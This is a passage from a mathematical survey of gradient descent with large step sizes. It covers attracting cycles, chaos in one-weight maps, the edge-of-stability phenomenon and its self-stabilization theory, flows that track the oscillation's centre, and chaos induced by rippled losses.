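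Let p be a point of an attracting cycle, and let F be φ repeated enough times that F(p) = p and F′(p) is not negative. The starting points around p that converge to it under F form an interval, which is bounded because runs that start far enough out diverge. Suppose that F′ is never zero in this interval. Then F is increasing there, so it leaves both ends of the interval fixed. By the mean value theorem, the slope of F equals 1 somewhere to the left of p and somewhere to the right. The slope at p is below 1 because p attracts, so the slope must have a positive local minimum in between. At such a minimum F″ = 0 and F‴ ≥ 0, which would make SF zero or positive, and this is impossible.

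So F′ is zero at some point in the interval, and a run starting at that point passes through w_c or −w_c, the only two points where φ′ = 0. Every attracting cycle therefore attracts at least one of these two points. A run can't converge to two different cycles, so the map has at most two attracting cycles. Since φ(−w) = −φ(w), two attracting cycles are mirror images of each other, and a single one is symmetric about 0.

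One run from w_c therefore finds an attracting cycle if one exists, and a run from −w_c finds its mirror image. Hofmann uses runs from these two starting points to draw the map's bifurcation diagram, which plots the long-run values of the weight against η. Chen and colleagues add that when an attracting cycle exists, nearly every start with |w| < √(1 + 2/η) ends up on it or on its mirror image.

### The two wells join

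Up to a certain step size, a run that has settled around one minimum never gets past w² = 1 + 1/η, beyond which a step carries the weight across 0. The highest value it can reach is φ(w_c), whose square is 4(1 + η)³/(27η). Setting this equal to 1 + 1/η gives 4(1 + η)² = 27, so the wells join at

η = √27/2 − 1 ≈ 1.598

Above this threshold, a chaotic run can cross from one well to the other and back, and the two mirror-image attractors merge into one. Farid saw this crossing begin near η = 1.6.

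The crossings don't matter in the linear network, because its output is w² in either well. Hofmann points out that they do matter in a network with a ReLU unit after the first weight. Once that weight is negative, the unit outputs 0, both gradients vanish, and training stops permanently at a positive loss.

### The exactly solvable case η = 2

At η = 2, as the first section described, the substitution w = √2·cos θ turns training into tripling an angle, up to a change of sign. The reason is the identity

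φ(w) = 3w − 2w³ = −√2(4cos³θ − 3cos θ) = −√2·cos 3θ

The third Chebyshev polynomial, 4x³ − 3x, maps cos θ to cos 3θ. Since −cos 3θ = cos(3θ + π), the change of sign adds half a turn to the tripled angle.

The uniform distribution of angles is invariant because any short arc of new angles comes from three arcs of old angles, each a third as long. A small interval dw corresponds to angles of total size 2dw/√(2 − w²) out of a full circle of 2π, so the invariant measure of the weight has density

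1/(π√(2 − w²)) for |w| < √2

This is the arcsine distribution. It puts about 24% of its probability within 0.1 of an endpoint, although those two regions make up only 7% of the interval.

The Lyapunov exponent of ln 3 follows from the same substitution. By the chain rule, |φ′(w)| = 3|sin 3θ|/|sin θ|, so

average of ln|φ′| = ln 3 + average of ln|sin 3θ| − average of ln|sin θ|

For nearly every starting point, θ and 3θ are both uniformly distributed on the circle in the long run, so the last two averages cancel. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) proves that ln 3 is also a lower bound on the topological entropy of gradient descent for factorization with scalar weights. Topological entropy is a growth rate for the number of distinguishable trajectories.

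The average loss of 1/8 also follows, because the loss at angle θ is (2cos²θ − 1)²/4 = cos²(2θ)/4. The output 2cos²θ averages exactly 1, the target, although it differs from the target at almost every step.

The attractor at η = 2 is the whole interval from −√2 to √2. Its basin extends to ±√(1 + 2/η), which is also ±√2 at this step size, so the attractor fills the basin and any start outside it diverges.

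### Above 2

For step sizes slightly above 2, φ(w_c) is greater than √(1 + 2/η). Runs that start close to w_c or −w_c then land outside the bounded region and diverge. Chen and colleagues prove that nearly every run that starts inside the region eventually diverges. Bounded runs still exist, including infinitely many cycles, but their starting points have zero total length.

When η is slightly above 2, the weight can move irregularly within the old interval for many steps before it escapes and diverges. The two gaps through which it escapes have a total width of about √(2(η − 2)), and the arcsine density near them is about 0.26, so the chance of escaping at each step is about 0.37·√(η − 2). A typical run leaves the interval after about 27 steps at η = 2.01 and about 270 at η = 2.0001.

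### Deeper chains

A chain of L equal weights has output w^L, and gradient descent changes each weight to

w − ηw^(L−1)(w^L − 1)

The curvature at the minimum w = 1 is L, so the limit on the step size is 2/L. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues (2025) found that for a chain of matrices whose layers all have the same singular values, the sharpness at the minimum is Lσ^(2−2/L), where σ is the largest singular value of the target matrix. Once the layers' singular vectors line up, each singular value evolves as its own scalar chain. In their simulation of a three-layer network, the singular values went through period doubling to chaos as the step size grew.

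To compare depths, Hofmann rescales the step size to c = ηL/2, so that the minimum always loses stability at c = 1, and follows the output u = w^L. One step changes u to

u·[1 − (2c/L)·u^(1−2/L)·(u − 1)]^L

For large L, the bracket has the form 1 − x/L with x close to 2cu(u − 1), and (1 − x/L)^L tends to e^(−x). The map therefore approaches

u·exp(2cu(1 − u))

which is a relative of the Ricker map, u·exp(r(1 − u)), a classical model of population growth. Apart from a change of scale, depth makes little difference to the early thresholds:

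| Change | Two layers (c = η) | Limit of many layers |
|---|---|---|
| loss can start to rise | 0.828 | 0.722 |
| minimum loses stability | 1 | 1 |
| two-cycle loses stability | 1.236 | 1.252 |
| doublings accumulate | 1.302 | 1.327 |
| typical runs diverge | 2 | never |

When Hofmann describes the chain by its output, the map also has one hump and a negative Schwarzian derivative at every even depth, so a single starting point is still enough to find the attracting cycle.

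The last row differs because the exponential pulls any large output back towards 0 in one step. In a chain of finite depth, runs can still diverge, but only after the output has become large. With 100 layers and c = 1.1, a run diverges if its initial output is above about 10.3, compared with 2.8 for two layers. The margin in the weights is much narrower with 100 layers, where a run diverges if each weight starts 2.4% too large, while with two layers each weight must start more than 68% too large. With 100 layers, nearly every start diverges once c exceeds about 4.5, which corresponds to a step size of about 0.09.

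## With many minima available, does training cycle or move to a flatter one?

In the one-weight models of the previous section, both minima have the same curvature, so neither is stable once the step size passes the stability limit. But in a network with a continuum of zero-loss solutions, the sharpness usually varies along the zero-loss set, so a run that can't settle at a sharp solution may still settle at a flatter one.

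### Sharpness climbs to 2/η and stays there

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) tracks the sharpness of networks trained with full-batch gradient descent at a constant step size. Its basic example is a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units that learns to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. With squared error and a step size of 2/600, the sharpness dips briefly and then rises until the network classifies 99% of the images correctly, but it never reaches the threshold of 600. The paper calls this rise progressive sharpening.

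With η = 0.01, the threshold is 200, and the sharpness reaches it partway through training. On a parabola the run would now diverge, and at first the network's weights behave the same way, oscillating along the Hessian's top eigenvector with growing amplitude. The loss falls smoothly while the oscillation is small, then spikes after about 215 steps. But the run doesn't diverge. It enters a regime called the edge of stability, where the sharpness stays at or just above 200 for the rest of training and the loss goes up and down from step to step while falling over hundreds of steps.

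Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern in eleven architectures trained on these images, with both squared error and cross-entropy. They also found it in networks with batch normalization, in a Transformer trained on text and in deep linear networks. The next few eigenvalues of the Hessian also rose to about 2/η.

Avoiding the edge of stability can take many more training steps. When Cohen and colleagues trained a standard VGG image classifier by numerically following gradient flow, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To keep the sharpness below the threshold of 2/η throughout, gradient descent would need a step size η below 2/2,227.6 ≈ 0.0009, and therefore at least 16,622 steps. At η = 0.16, where the threshold is 12.5, the network finished training in 329 steps.

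Many of the networks followed gradient flow closely until the sharpness reached 2/η. These networks reach the edge of stability if the step size is larger than 2 divided by the peak sharpness along the flow. Sharpness rises less in wider or shallower networks and on easier tasks. Cohen and colleagues could not explain why sharpening happens, and most theories of the edge of stability assume it.

Where the sharpness stops rising depends on the step size as well as the shape of the loss. Cohen and colleagues trained a network at η = 2/200 until the sharpness reached the threshold 2/η = 200, then cut the step size to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to climb again and levelled off at 300. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, halved the step size when the sharpness first reached 2/η, and the sharpness then climbed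 to the new threshold, 4/η.

### The feedback

*Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) explains why the oscillation doesn't grow without bound. In this section, λ is the sharpness, e is the unit vector along the sharpest direction, y is the weights' displacement along e, and s = λ − 2/η is how far the sharpness exceeds the threshold.

One step multiplies y by 1 − ηλ, which equals −(1 + ηs). The displacement changes sign at every step, and its size grows when s is positive and shrinks when s is negative.

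The oscillation in turn changes the sharpness. Suppose the weights alternate between w + ye and w − ye. The average loss at these two points is approximately

f(w) + y²λ(w)/2

Over a pair of steps, the centre w therefore moves roughly as if gradient descent were lowering this sum instead of f alone. The oscillation penalizes sharpness with weight y²/2. This penalty comes from the third-order term in the Taylor expansion of the loss, because the gradient of the sharpness, ∇λ, is the third derivative of f applied twice to e.

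Let α = −∇f · ∇λ, which is positive when ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and let β = ‖∇λ‖². Then each step gives approximately

y_next = −(1 + ηs)y
s_next = s + η(α − βy²/2)

While y is small, the sharpness rises by ηα per step. Once it passes the threshold, |y| grows exponentially. When |y| exceeds √(2α/β), the penalty outweighs the sharpening and the sharpness starts to fall. |y| keeps growing until the sharpness is back below the threshold, then shrinks, which allows the sharpness to rise again.

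These equations balance at |y| = √(2α/β) and s = 0. If α and β are constant and the steps are small, |y| and s circulate around this point on closed loops, like the numbers of predators and prey in the Lotka–Volterra model. The loops are not attractors, because a small push moves a run onto a neighbouring loop. With finite steps, the path spirals outwards, because each step multiplies the distance from the balance point by about 1 + η²α. But in Damian and colleagues' experiments, |y| and s settled near the balance point after a few cycles. Their full equations contain a likely source of damping that the simplified ones omit. A displacement that lowers the sharpness partly decays, because the Hessian also has curvature in that direction.

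The feedback also explains why the loss keeps falling. The centre of the oscillation follows gradient descent on f with the sharpness constrained to at most 2/η. The constraint removes movement along only two directions, e and ∇λ, so the centre's loss still falls steadily. The actual loss is higher by about y²/η. This gap is bounded, so the actual loss also falls over the long run, with spikes.

Damian and colleagues prove that this description stays accurate for on the order of 1/(η√α) steps, under conditions on the loss that they checked numerically. In tests on small fully connected and convolutional networks and a two-layer Transformer, it predicted the loss, the sharpness and the distance from the constrained path. The proof assumes that progressive sharpening continues throughout and that only one eigenvalue is near the threshold. When several reached it, the motion looked much more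 irregular.

### What settles at 2/η with mini-batches

With mini-batches, the full-batch sharpness usually levels off below 2/η, and lower for smaller batches. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, looked for a quantity that does settle at the threshold. For each mini-batch, let g be the gradient of its loss and H_B the Hessian of its loss. Their Batch Sharpness is

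average of gᵀH_B g / average of ‖g‖²

where both averages run over mini-batches. It measures the curvature that SGD meets along its own steps. In networks trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and of SVHN (photographs of house numbers), this quantity rose to about 2/η and stayed there, across the step sizes and batch sizes they tried.

Batch Sharpness can be much larger than full-batch sharpness. In the perpendicular case from the mini-batch section, with N examples and batches of one, it is N times as large near the zero-loss set, so the full-batch sharpness is only 2/(ηN) when Batch Sharpness reaches 2/η.

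Oscillation alone doesn't show that a run is at the edge of stability. With the two losses (w − 1)²/2 and (w + 1)²/2, SGD never comes to rest at any step size, although every batch has curvature 1. At η = 1/2, the Batch Sharpness is 1, below the threshold 2/η = 4. To tell this oscillation from instability, Andreyev and Beneventano changed the step size or the batch size during training. When they did so before the Batch Sharpness had reached 2/η, the oscillation quickly settled at a new size, but when they did so afterwards, the loss spiked and the run jumped to a different region. Similar jumps occurred without any intervention when SGD happened to draw several unusually steep batches in a row.

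Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, added gradient noise to the feedback equations to explain the lower full-batch sharpness. If σ² is the variance of the noise along e, the average of y² evolves approximately as

(1 + ηs)² · (average of y²) + η²σ²

The noise keeps adding to the oscillation, so the average of y² can hold steady only if s is negative. For the sharpness to hold steady too, the average of y² must equal 2α/β. Solving the two conditions gives

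s ≈ −ηβσ²/(4α)

Smaller batches have a larger σ² and so a lower sharpness. Liao and colleagues report that the formula matched the measured gaps in three kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10. The derivation assumes that the fluctuations of y² and s are uncorrelated and that only one eigenvalue is near the threshold. It also treats σ² as independent of y, which fits the perpendicular case poorly because the noise there comes from the displacement and disappears with it.

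### Flows that follow the centre

Gradient flow doesn't depend on η, so it can't describe the edge of stability. Several groups have proposed continuous-time equations that follow the slowly moving centre of the oscillation instead of every step.

Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, uses three coupled equations for the centre w, the direction e and the half-length y of the oscillation:

dw/dt = −½[∇f(w + ye) + ∇f(w − ye)]
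de/dt = 2(H − (eᵀHe)I)e
dy/dt = (λ(w) − 2/η)y

The first equation moves the centre along the average of the gradients at the two ends, the second turns e towards the top eigenvector of the Hessian H, and the third makes the oscillation grow or shrink. One step of gradient descent corresponds to a time of η. The sharpness stabilizes under these equations without a constraint forcing it to.

Marion compares Edge Flow with two earlier models that share the idea of a moving centre. A group that included Cohen and Damian introduced Central Flow in 2025, and Regis and Chewi introduced Rod Flow in 2026.

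| Model | Description of the oscillation | What sets its size | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Flow | random displacement with a covariance matrix | whatever keeps the sharpness from exceeding 2/η at that moment | the delay between sharpness and oscillation |
| Rod Flow | rod with an orientation matrix | its own equation | stabilization at the onset of the edge, according to Marion |
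| Edge Flow | one direction and one length | its own equation | oscillation in several directions at once |

Marion ran Edge Flow alongside gradient descent for four architectures and two losses on small subsets of CIFAR-10, and Central Flow for one of these cases. Both flows tracked the loss and the overall trend in sharpness. Edge Flow also reproduced the overshoot and damped oscillation that occur when the sharpness first reaches 2/η, whereas Central Flow holds the sharpness at that threshold. Once several eigenvalues had reached 2/η, the sharpness under gradient descent settled somewhat above it, and Edge Flow reproduced only part of this excess.

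Edge Flow needs a small minimum value for y to stand in for the rounding errors and other disturbances that start the oscillation. In a small network, raising this minimum or solving the centre's equation with finer steps made the first loss spike smaller without changing the later course of training. Marion concludes that the spikes come from taking too coarse a step through a sharp turn, and that self-stabilization doesn't require them.

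Marion gives no error bound, but the two-minimum loss (w² − 1)²/4 shows one source of error. For η above 1, Edge Flow settles into a steady oscillation whose half-length y satisfies y² = (2/9)(1 − 1/η), while the exact two-cycle has y² = (1/4)(1 − 1/η). Edge Flow's half-length is about 6% too small because it uses the curvature at the centre instead of the average curvature between the two ends. Its oscillation is also stable at every η above 1, whereas gradient descent moves to a four-cycle at η ≈ 1.236. Edge Flow can't reproduce the four-cycle because it assumes that the displacement only changes sign at each step.

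### Three outcomes at the flattest solutions

The feedback equations describe a run that is still reducing its loss. On the zero-loss set the gradient vanishes, so α is zero and only the oscillation changes the sharpness. MacDonald and Vidal (2026), in *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size*, analysed this situation near the flattest zero-loss points, those where the sharpness is at a minimum along the set. They proved that for squared error, in suitable coordinates, gradient descent takes the form

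x_next = x − ζy²∇λ(x)
y_next = (1 − ηλ(x))y + y³

plus smaller terms. Here x is the position along the zero-loss set, y is a rescaled displacement in the sharpest direction, and ζ is a positive coefficient. Displacements in the other steep directions shrink on their own. The first equation is gradient descent on the sharpness, with a step size proportional to y².

The result requires the matrix J of output gradients to have full rank on the zero-loss set, the largest eigenvalue to be distinct from the second, and the sharpness to rise quadratically away from the flattest points. Gradient descent must also keep a run that starts on the line through a flattest point, in its sharpest direction, on that line. A further condition on the third and fourth derivatives makes the y³ term positive, and plays the same role as the inequality 3(f‴)² > f″f⁗, which determines whether a one-weight minimum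 gives way to a stable two-cycle.

Let λ* be the sharpness at the flattest points. When ηλ is close to 2, the second equation gives

|y_next| = |y|(ηλ − 1 − y²)

and the outcome depends on ηλ*.

If ηλ* is below 2 and a run starts at a steeper point, its oscillations may grow at first, but the drift carries it to where ηλ(x) is below 2. From there |y| shrinks geometrically, so the sum of y² over the remaining steps is finite and the total remaining drift is limited. The run converges to a solution that is flat enough for the step size but not the flattest available.

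If ηλ* = 2, a run at a flattest point follows |y_next| = |y|(1 − y²). Then 1/y² grows by about 2 per step, so |y| is about 1/√(2t) after t steps. The sum of y², about 1/(2t) at step t, diverges, so the total drift has no limit and runs that start slightly away from the flattest points converge to them. MacDonald and Vidal prove that the distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√t.

If ηλ* is slightly above 2, |y| grows when y² is below ηλ* − 2 and shrinks when it is above. The run therefore approaches a two-cycle with

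y² = ηλ* − 2

Each step multiplies a small deviation from this amplitude by 1 − 2(ηλ* − 2), so the deviation shrinks. Because y stays away from zero, the drift continues at a steady rate, and the centre of the cycle converges exponentially fast to the flattest points.

MacDonald and Vidal tested all three cases by factorizing a 2 × 2 matrix into three layers. They ran each case five times and found the predicted rates. Their theorems apply only when training starts close to the flattest points, so they do not cover progressive sharpening or most of the time a network spends at the edge of stability.

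### Two weights that start out unequal

For f = (uv − 1)²/2, the flattest zero-loss points are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with sharpness 2, so training switches from converging to cycling at learning rate η = 1. Each step multiplies the imbalance Δ = u² − v² by 1 − η²r², where r = uv − 1 is the error. Near η = 1, the rescaled y² is about 2r².

If η is exactly 1 and a run starts close to (1, 1) with unequal weights, then after t steps r has size about 1/√(2t) and the imbalance Δ is about √(2/t). After 10,000 steps, Δ is still about 0.014.

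At η = 1.1, the run approaches the two-cycle of the previous section, in which both weights alternate between 0.815 and 1.116. Hofmann showed that two steps around this cycle multiply a small imbalance between the weights by exactly 3 − 2η, which is 0.8 here, so the imbalance halves about every six steps. In Hofmann's simulations, the equal-weight line attracted nearby runs for every η between 1 and 2, and the attraction faded to nothing at 2. Nearby runs with unequal weights therefore end up with the same period doublings and chaos as the one-weight map, though the evidence for the chaotic step sizes is numerical.

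When η is below 1, a run that starts near a point that is too steep moves to a flatter one in a single burst of oscillation. With η = 0.5, points with sharpness above 4 are too steep. According to Hofmann's formula, a run that starts almost exactly on the curve where the sharpness is 4.2 ends where it is about 3.8. The weight u falls from about 1.99 to 1.87, crossing into the stable arc, which ends at 1.93.

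The symmetry of this example follows from the feedback equations. With α = 0 and small steps, s² + βy²/2 stays constant. Since y is almost zero at the beginning and end of the burst, s ends at minus its starting value.

When the curvature varies along the oscillation itself, it limits the oscillation directly. Each step then multiplies |y| by about 1 + ηs − Ky², where K > 0 measures the strength of this limit. In a long burst, y² follows the value ηs/K as s falls, so the oscillation is already small when the sharpness reaches 2/η. Solving the equations shows that the burst ends at

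s ≈ −ηβ/(4K)

wherever it started, provided that the starting excess was much larger than ηβ/(4K). If the excess was much smaller, the run again ends about as far below the threshold as it started above.

Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, proved a precise version for losses of the form l(uv) with small step sizes. Gan calls a minimum of l product-stable if 3(l‴)² > l″l⁗ there, which is the inequality from the one-weight case. Gradient descent on l alone settles into a two-cycle when η is slightly above 2/l″. On l(uv), runs that start near the zero-loss curve with a sharpness a little above 2/η converge, and if the excess isn't too small, the final sharpness is

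2/η − 3(l″)⁴η / (3(l‴)² − l″l⁗)

plus smaller terms. For l(z) = (z² − 1)²/4, the gap is about η/2. At η = 0.01, the sharpness ends about 0.005 below the threshold of 200. The condition also covers binary cross-entropy when its minimum is finite.

Squared error, l(z) = (z − 1)²/2, has zero third and fourth derivatives, so it is not product-stable, and the final sharpness depends on where the burst began. This explains a contrast that Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*. Matrix factorization can converge from a region that is too steep, but it often ends well below 2/η, whereas real networks end just below it. Zhu and colleagues constructed a simple function on which training also ends just below 2/η. Up to a constant factor, it is the loss (u²v² − 1)²/4 just discussed.

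### Singular modes that cycle separately

As Ghosh and colleagues found for deep linear networks, each singular value evolves as its own scalar chain once the layers' singular vectors line up. For L layers and a target matrix with singular values σ₁ > σ₂ > …, Hofmann calculates that the balanced solution for the ith singular value loses stability at

η = 2/(Lσᵢ^(2−2/L))

so the largest singular value reaches its limit first. With two layers, the limits are 1/σ₁, 1/σ₂ and so on. At a step size between the first two, the largest mode cycles while all the others converge.

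Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, proved that for two-layer linear networks the first two-cycle appears at η = 1/σ₁ whatever the hidden width, as long as the network is wide enough to fit the target. The cycle grows continuously from zero amplitude, as it does in the two-weight network. Extra width does enlarge the set of flattest solutions, and so the set of places where the cycle can occur. MacDonald and Vidal show that the set of flattest solutions is a continuum, because the top mode can lie along any direction in each hidden layer and the remaining modes have many factorizations.

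The modes stay separate only if the singular vectors stay aligned. For two layers and two modes, with the first mode on its two-cycle, Hofmann proves that the alignment is stable exactly when

η(σ₁ + σ₂) < 2

With σ₁ = 1, η = 1.1 and σ₂ = 0.5, η(σ₁ + σ₂) is 1.65 and the alignment holds. If σ₂ is 0.9 instead, the value is 2.09, and the alignment breaks down even though the second mode alone would still converge. In Hofmann's simulations, such runs ended in a persistent oscillation with misaligned layers and positive loss.

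The other modes can converge fastest at a step size above the first limit. For σ₂/σ₁ = 1/2, the best step size below the limit shrinks deviations to a third of their size at each step. Hofmann finds that η = 1.12/σ₁ shrinks them to 12% per step, but the top mode's deviation is then measured from the two-cycle, so that mode doesn't fit its target until the step size is lowered. Kalra, He and Barkeshli (2025) found longer cycles and chaos at still larger step sizes, as MacDonald and Vidal recount.

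### When the edge is the attractor

The constrained picture can be used to decide whether a run will leave the edge of stability. The centre of the oscillation lowers f subject to λ ≤ 2/η. If it converges to a zero-loss point that satisfies the constraint, ∇f tends to zero, and so do the sharpening rate α and the oscillation that balances it. The edge of stability is then temporary, but it has a lasting effect on which zero-loss solution the run reaches.

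If every solution within reach is too steep, the centre stops where ∇f and the sharpness penalty cancel:

∇f = −(y²/2)∇λ

The gradient isn't zero at the point of lowest loss with curvature at most 2/η, so the oscillation continues and the attractor is a two-cycle around that point. For the two-minimum loss at η = 1.1, the point is w ≈ 0.969, and the exact midpoint of the two-cycle is 0.965. This reasoning assumes a single eigenvalue at the threshold and a step size small enough that the two-cycle is still stable.

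Sharpness near 2/η doesn't tell the two cases apart. Litman rewrites the change in loss over one step as

f(w_next) − f(w) = −(d²/2)(2/η − c)

where d is the length of the step and c is a weighted average of the curvature along it. Adding this up over a run gives

sum of d²(2/η − c) = 2(initial loss − final loss)

If the loss stays bounded and the sum of d² grows without limit, the average of c weighted by d² must approach 2/η. This holds for every such run, including two-cycles and chaotic runs.

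The identity doesn't force convergent runs to 2/η, although Litman describes the threshold as a global attractor for training. On a parabola with curvature 1, a run with η = 0.1 that starts at 1 has a total d² of about 0.053. Without progressive sharpening, c stays at 1, far below the threshold of 20.

In the networks that Cohen and colleagues trained, the edge of stability looks more like a passing phase than a lasting cycle. The loss kept falling at the edge, and the VGG network reached 99% accuracy while training there. But the runs stopped at high accuracy, and no theorem covers a real network's training from when it first reaches the stability threshold to its limit.

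Training can also leave the edge of stability when the loss is cross-entropy. On data that the network classifies perfectly, this loss approaches zero only as the outputs grow without bound, and its curvature vanishes as they grow. Cohen and colleagues saw the sharpness drop late in training with this loss. Gan notes that, for this reason, the edge of stability is always temporary in logistic regression on separable data, where theorists have analysed the process in detail.

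## When is the long-run outcome chaotic?

"Chaos" can refer to three different claims about training. First, the update map can have cycles of every length and a wide variety of trajectories, all on a set of zero volume that a random start never hits. Second, a run can move irregularly for a while before it converges, cycles or diverges, which is called transient chaos. Third, the map can have a chaotic attractor, on which typical runs stay irregular forever. Only the third describes a long-run outcome of training from random weights, and much of the literature proves one of the two weaker claims.

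### Counting trajectories

In 1975, Li and Yorke defined chaos for continuous maps of an interval into itself. Such a map is chaotic in their sense if it has a cycle of every length and an uncountable set S of starting points that meets two conditions: any two runs from S come arbitrarily close to each other again and again, but the gap between them does not converge to zero, and no run from S approaches a cycle.

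Their theorem makes this easy to check, since it is enough to find one point that moves up on two successive steps and then, on the third, falls back to where it started or lower. A point that does the same with the directions reversed also works. Every three-cycle contains a point of one kind or the other.

Topological entropy measures how fast the number of distinguishable runs grows with their length. Two runs are distinguishable if they are more than ε apart at some point in the first N steps. If the largest number of starting points whose runs are all distinguishable from one another grows like e^(hN), the entropy is the limit of h as ε goes to zero. Tripling an angle has entropy ln 3, because each step triples the number of distinguishable runs.

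Both properties can hold even when typical runs are regular. In the one-weight model of the earlier sections, with loss (w² − 1)²/4 and η ≈ 1.453, there is an attracting three-cycle through 0.326, 0.750 and 1.227. These points bound a left interval, from 0.326 to 0.750, and a right interval, from 0.750 to 1.227. After one step, the image of the left interval covers the right one, and the image of the right interval covers both. So for every sequence of lefts and rights with no two lefts in a row, some run visits the intervals in that order. There are 144 such sequences of length ten and 17,711 of length twenty. These counts are Fibonacci numbers, which grow with each added step by a factor approaching the golden ratio, about 1.618, so the entropy is at least ln 1.618 ≈ 0.48. Yet nearly every bounded run at this step size settles on a three-cycle, where the Lyapunov exponent is negative.

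### Chaos that lasts and chaos that ends

The same model has chaotic attractors at η = 2, where each training step triples an angle, and at η ≈ 1.361, where the last two chaotic bands join. At η ≈ 1.361, a run from w_c, the peak of the update map, goes 0.760, 1.197, 0.492 and then lands on the minimum at 1, which is unstable there. Any attracting cycle would have to attract the run from w_c or the one from −w_c, but both end on unstable points, so no attracting cycle exists. A theorem Misiurewicz proved in 1981 then gives an invariant measure with a density and a positive Lyapunov exponent. Nearly every run that starts near 1 wanders over the interval from 0.492 to 1.197 forever.

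A small change in step size can turn chaos back into an attracting cycle. For the related maps x² − c, Jakobson proved in 1981 that the values of c with a chaotic attractor have positive total length. Later work showed that values with an attracting cycle lie arbitrarily close to every value in the range.

Just above η = 2, the chaos is transient, and typical runs wander irregularly before they diverge. The entropy is still ln 3, because the map stretches each of three separate intervals over the whole bounded region, and runs that never escape can visit those intervals in any order. Positive entropy therefore doesn't imply that typical runs stay chaotic.

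### Five phases of a cubic map

Chen and colleagues based their classification on the cubic map that the rescaled error z follows in phase retrieval. For an input x and target y, z is 2η‖x‖²((x·w)² − y), and a = 2η‖x‖²y takes the place that η has in the one-weight model. For starts with z between −a and 2, they define five phases:

| Phase | Range of a | Usual long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
| monotonic | up to 0.828 | zero error, shrinking at every step |
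| catapult | 0.828 to 1 | zero error, sometimes after rises |
| periodic | 1 to a* | a cycle, or chaotic bands |
| chaotic | a* to 2 | a chaotic attractor, or a cycle |
| divergent | above 2 | the error grows without bound |

The labels "periodic" and "chaotic" depend on whether the map has Li–Yorke chaos, so they don't always describe typical runs. The attractor at 1.361 is chaotic, but that value is in the periodic phase because the map has no three-cycle there. The value 1.453 is in the chaotic phase even though the map has an attracting three-cycle there.

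Chen and colleagues' theorem places a* only between 1 and 2. They conjecture that a* is the smallest a for which the peak of the map lies on a three-cycle, which is about 1.4531. The true value must be slightly lower, because that cycle is attracting and survives small changes in a, so it already exists a little below 1.4531. Expanding the map around its peak shows that the cycle first appears at about 1.4505.

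The theorem's claim that the error rises along nearly every run in the catapult phase also needs correcting, because it fails for runs that start close to the minimum. At a = 0.9, a run from z = 0.1 has errors of size 0.1, 0.09, 0.062, 0.054 and so on, without any rise.

When the training inputs are perpendicular to one another, each example follows its own copy of the map. The total loss goes to zero if the largest a is at most 1, stays bounded without going to zero if it is between 1 and 2, and diverges if it is above 2. In simulations with 80 perpendicular inputs and networks of 5 to 25 hidden units, Chen and colleagues set the largest a at values from 0.3 to 1.8 and saw the four bounded phases. Similar phases appeared with inputs that weren't perpendicular, but the theory doesn't cover that case because the errors on different examples then affect one another.

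### Ripples that act like noise

On a smooth loss with a single length scale, chaos needs a step size above the stability limit of the minimum. Much shorter steps are enough if the loss has fine ripples. Kong and Tao (2020), in *Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent*, studied losses such as

f(x) = f₀(x) + ε sin(x/ε)

where f₀ is smooth and ε is tiny. The ripples are only about ε high, but their slope, cos(x/ε), reaches 1, and their curvature reaches 1/ε. If η is well below ε, the run stops in a nearby ripple. If η is too large for f₀, the run diverges. In between, each step jumps over many ripples, and the slope it meets on landing depends on exactly where in a ripple it lands.

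With η = 0.1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, one step spreads the points of a single ripple over a distance of 0.2, which is about 32,000 ripples. The Lyapunov exponent is approximately ln(η/ε) − ln 2 = ln 50,000 ≈ 10.8, where −ln 2 is the average of ln|sin|. So two runs that start 10⁻¹⁵ apart are about a tenth apart after three steps. Rounding errors alone separate a simulated run from the exact one within about four steps.

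Because the position within a ripple is so unpredictable, the ripple's slope acts like a random push. Kong and Tao compare gradient descent with the random map

x_next = x − ηf₀′(x) + ηζ

where ζ is a fresh random number at each step. For the sine ripple, ζ is the cosine of a uniformly random angle, with variance σ² = 1/2. They prove that if f₀ is strongly convex (its curvature stays above some positive number) and has bounded curvature, this random process converges exponentially fast to a unique invariant measure when η is small. When the noise has the same variance σ² in every direction, the density is close to a multiple of

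exp(−2f₀(x)/(ησ²))

This is a Gibbs distribution, the form physicists use for a system in thermal equilibrium, with the step size acting as the temperature. For f₀ = x²/2 and the sine ripple, the variance of x is about η/4, half the variance from mini-batch sampling in the example with losses (w − 1)²/2 and (w + 1)²/2, where the noise variance was 1.

Kong and Tao's simulations agree with this picture. With f₀ = x⁴/4, η = 0.1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the predicted density is proportional to exp(−10x⁴), which spreads the probability over roughly 180,000 ripples. The positions of many runs after the same number of steps settled into approximately this distribution, as did the positions along one long run. A two-dimensional example behaved the same way.

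The results for gradient descent itself are weaker. In one dimension, it provably has Li–Yorke chaos for small enough ε if η is below 1/L, where L bounds the curvature of f₀, and the slope of f₀ grows without limit in both directions. The link to the random map is conditional. If gradient descent has invariant measures with densities for a sequence of ε tending to zero, and these measures converge, their limit is invariant under the random map.

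The condition can fail. Kong and Tao construct losses on which the update map sends a whole short interval to a single fixed point, so any run that enters the interval ends up at that point and stays there. They argue that every run eventually enters the interval, which can't be literally true of runs on other cycles, and conclude that no invariant measure with a density exists. The construction is fragile because the curvature must equal exactly 1/η throughout the interval. It is impossible with an analytic loss, or under the earlier stability theorems' assumption that the update map is non-singular. But it shows that Li–Yorke chaos doesn't imply a chaotic attractor.

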